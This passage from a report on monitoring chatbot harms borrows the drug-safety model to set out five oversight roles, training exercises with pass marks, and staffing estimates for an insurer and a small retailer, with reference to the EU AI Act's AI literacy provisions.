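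The amended article does not specify the content or hours of training, or mention a test. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European AI Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. It is unclear whether the article covers an agent who never uses the chatbot but hears complaints about it. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Staff could meet this definition without knowing how to write a case report or replay a conversation.

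Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires more than Article 4, but only for high-risk systems. An insurer could probably comply with Article 4 by running a general course for all staff, but to find harm it needs to train people for particular jobs.

### Five roles

The table below divides the work along the drug safety chain, from report to decision, using tasks from the insurer's case. This division is an inference, and Gaube and colleagues and CIOMS divide the work differently. The last column is based on the drug safety curricula and, for reporters, on the trials of training.

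| Role | Tasks | Skills | Does drug safety already teach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line reporter | Notice possible harm, record it and pass it on the same day | Neutral questions, the member's own words, knowledge of current cover rules | Yes for why and how to report; no for the cover rules |
| Case handler | Complete and code reports, find duplicates, judge seriousness, follow up | Narratives, consistent coding, masking private data, saving logs and version details | Mostly; not the saving of chatbot versions and tool results |
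| Analyst | Find patterns, read samples, estimate rates, test filters and other AI tools | Fair comparisons, small numbers, random sampling, base rates | Largely; the testing of AI tools is a recent addition |
| Investigator | Secure evidence, find the cause, trace other people affected | Rival explanations, timelines, replay and ablation, version records, signs of an attack | Partly: explanations and timing, but not the technical work |
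| Accountable lead | Restrict the system, inform the supplier, authorities and members, and maintain the monitoring plan | Weighing harms, deciding early, plain writing, questioning suppliers | Partly: reporting duties and communication, but little on quick decisions |

For the lead, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists what a monitoring plan should settle before launch. The plan should state the normal level of performance, the data staff will need, the alert thresholds and how often someone reviews the results. It should also name the people responsible, the route for escalation and the conditions for going back to an earlier version or retiring the system. An insurer with such a plan would have known, before the nine cases arrived, who could stop the scan answers.

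The exercises and pass marks in the next table are suggestions, and nobody has tested whether people who pass them find more harm.

| Role | Exercise | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line reporter | Listen to 12 recorded calls. Four involve a chatbot error, and in two of those the member repeats a wrong rule without complaining | Report at least three of the four, each with the four basic elements, and no more than one unrelated call |
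| Case handler | Process 30 old complaints, including 14 serious cases and three pairs of duplicates. Software has suggested a code for each, and six codes are wrong | Miss no serious case, link all three pairs and correct at least five of the wrong codes |
| Analyst | Examine six months of old complaints that contain one planted fault and two harmless increases, then predict how many of a filter's flags will be real | Write down the comparison before calculating, find the fault, explain both increases and get the prediction right |
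| Investigator | Trace a wrong answer in a test copy of the chatbot in which a colleague has planted the cause | Save the evidence first, write down three possible explanations, and find the cause within a day |
| Accountable lead | Decide what to do about nine suspicious transcripts while colleagues play the supplier and an angry member | Within an hour, restrict the test copy as narrowly as the risk allows, set a condition for lifting the restriction and send every message |

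The handler's exercise deliberately includes many serious cases. A handler who recognises only 80% of serious cases has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of catching all of them in a test with five, but only about a 4% chance in a test with 14. The reporter's exercise is a weaker test. An agent who notices only half of the relevant calls would still catch at least three out of four about 31% of the time, but would do so in two separate tests only about 10% of the time. Repeating the exercise every six months with new calls would also fit the evidence that the effect of training on reporting fades within months.

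Experienced staff should take each test before anyone uses it to judge newcomers. If the best claims specialist misses two of the four calls, the recordings may be unclear or the cover rules may be too complicated to remember. If the rules are the problem, a searchable page of current rules would probably help agents more than another hour of training.

### Staffing the insurer and a firm of 50

The insurer needs five roles but far fewer than five new departments. Suppose each of its 167 monthly complaints takes an agent ten minutes to record and a case handler 45 minutes to process. Its 300 agents each get an hour of training twice a year, and investigators spend ten hours on each of six problems a month. A full-time reviewer reads the sample of conversations.

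For comparison, a hypothetical furniture retailer has 50 employees. Each month, its chatbot answers 2,000 questions about deliveries and returns and causes five complaints.

| Role | Insurer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line reporter | Call centre agents, 80 hours a month | Customer service staff, 1 hour |
| Case handler | Someone from the complaints team, 125 hours | Operations manager, 4 hours |
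| Analyst | Half-time analyst and full-time reviewer, 240 hours | Operations manager, 3 hours |
| Investigator | Claims specialist and engineer, 60 hours | Outside engineer, 3 hours |
| Accountable lead | Senior manager and deputy, 40 hours | Operations manager, with a director as deputy, 3 hours |
| Total | 545 hours | 14 hours |

Monitoring would take the insurer about 3.4 full-time employees, or two seconds of work per conversation. On the earlier figures, the insurer would need about 520 more agents if it switched the chatbot off, so monitoring would take less than 1% of that labour. If each case took twice as long to process, monitoring would take about 4.2 employees. The hours are assumptions, but they would have to be very wrong for monitoring to look unaffordable.

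The choice of lead matters more than these hours. If the lead is a manager whose bonus depends on how many calls the chatbot saves, she has a reason to wait for more evidence each time. The lead should come from outside the team that runs the chatbot, or at least have a deputy who does. The insurer needs a nurse or doctor on call, and a second claims specialist so that investigations don't stop when the first one is on holiday.

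The retailer spends about 25 seconds per conversation, roughly 13 times as much as the insurer, but learns less. Its operations manager reads 60 random conversations a month and every complaint, because five complaints a month are too few for disproportionality analysis. If none of the 60 conversations contains an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. After six months and 360 conversations without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.8%, provided the chatbot hasn't changed.

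Outside contractors can do much of the specialist work. Drug companies can contract out even the role of the qualified person, and the retailer could pay an engineer for a day each quarter to replay failures and test updates. The chatbot's supplier could do this more cheaply, but it has an interest in blaming the retailer's documents, so an independent engineer is better for serious cases. The contract needs to specify how quickly the engineer responds and who may read customers' conversations. In the EU, the amended Article 4 also directs the Commission and member states to support AI literacy, particularly in smaller firms.

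The manager should keep control of the chatbot's off switch. An outside engineer doesn't know that the retailer extended its return period in November, and can't decide on a Saturday whether to disappoint customers by turning the chatbot off or risk giving them a wrong deadline by leaving it on. The manager and the director therefore both need to know how to turn it off.

Small firms could also pool their reports, as countries did when they joined the WHO programme. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen at this retailer about once every five months, and the manager would probably take it for a customer's mistake. Among 40 similar retailers with the same supplier, it would happen about eight times a month. A trade association could employ one analyst to look for repeated failures in the retailers' roughly 200 monthly complaints. All 40 retailers would have to mask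 customers' names, use the same short list of failure codes and record the chatbot's version.
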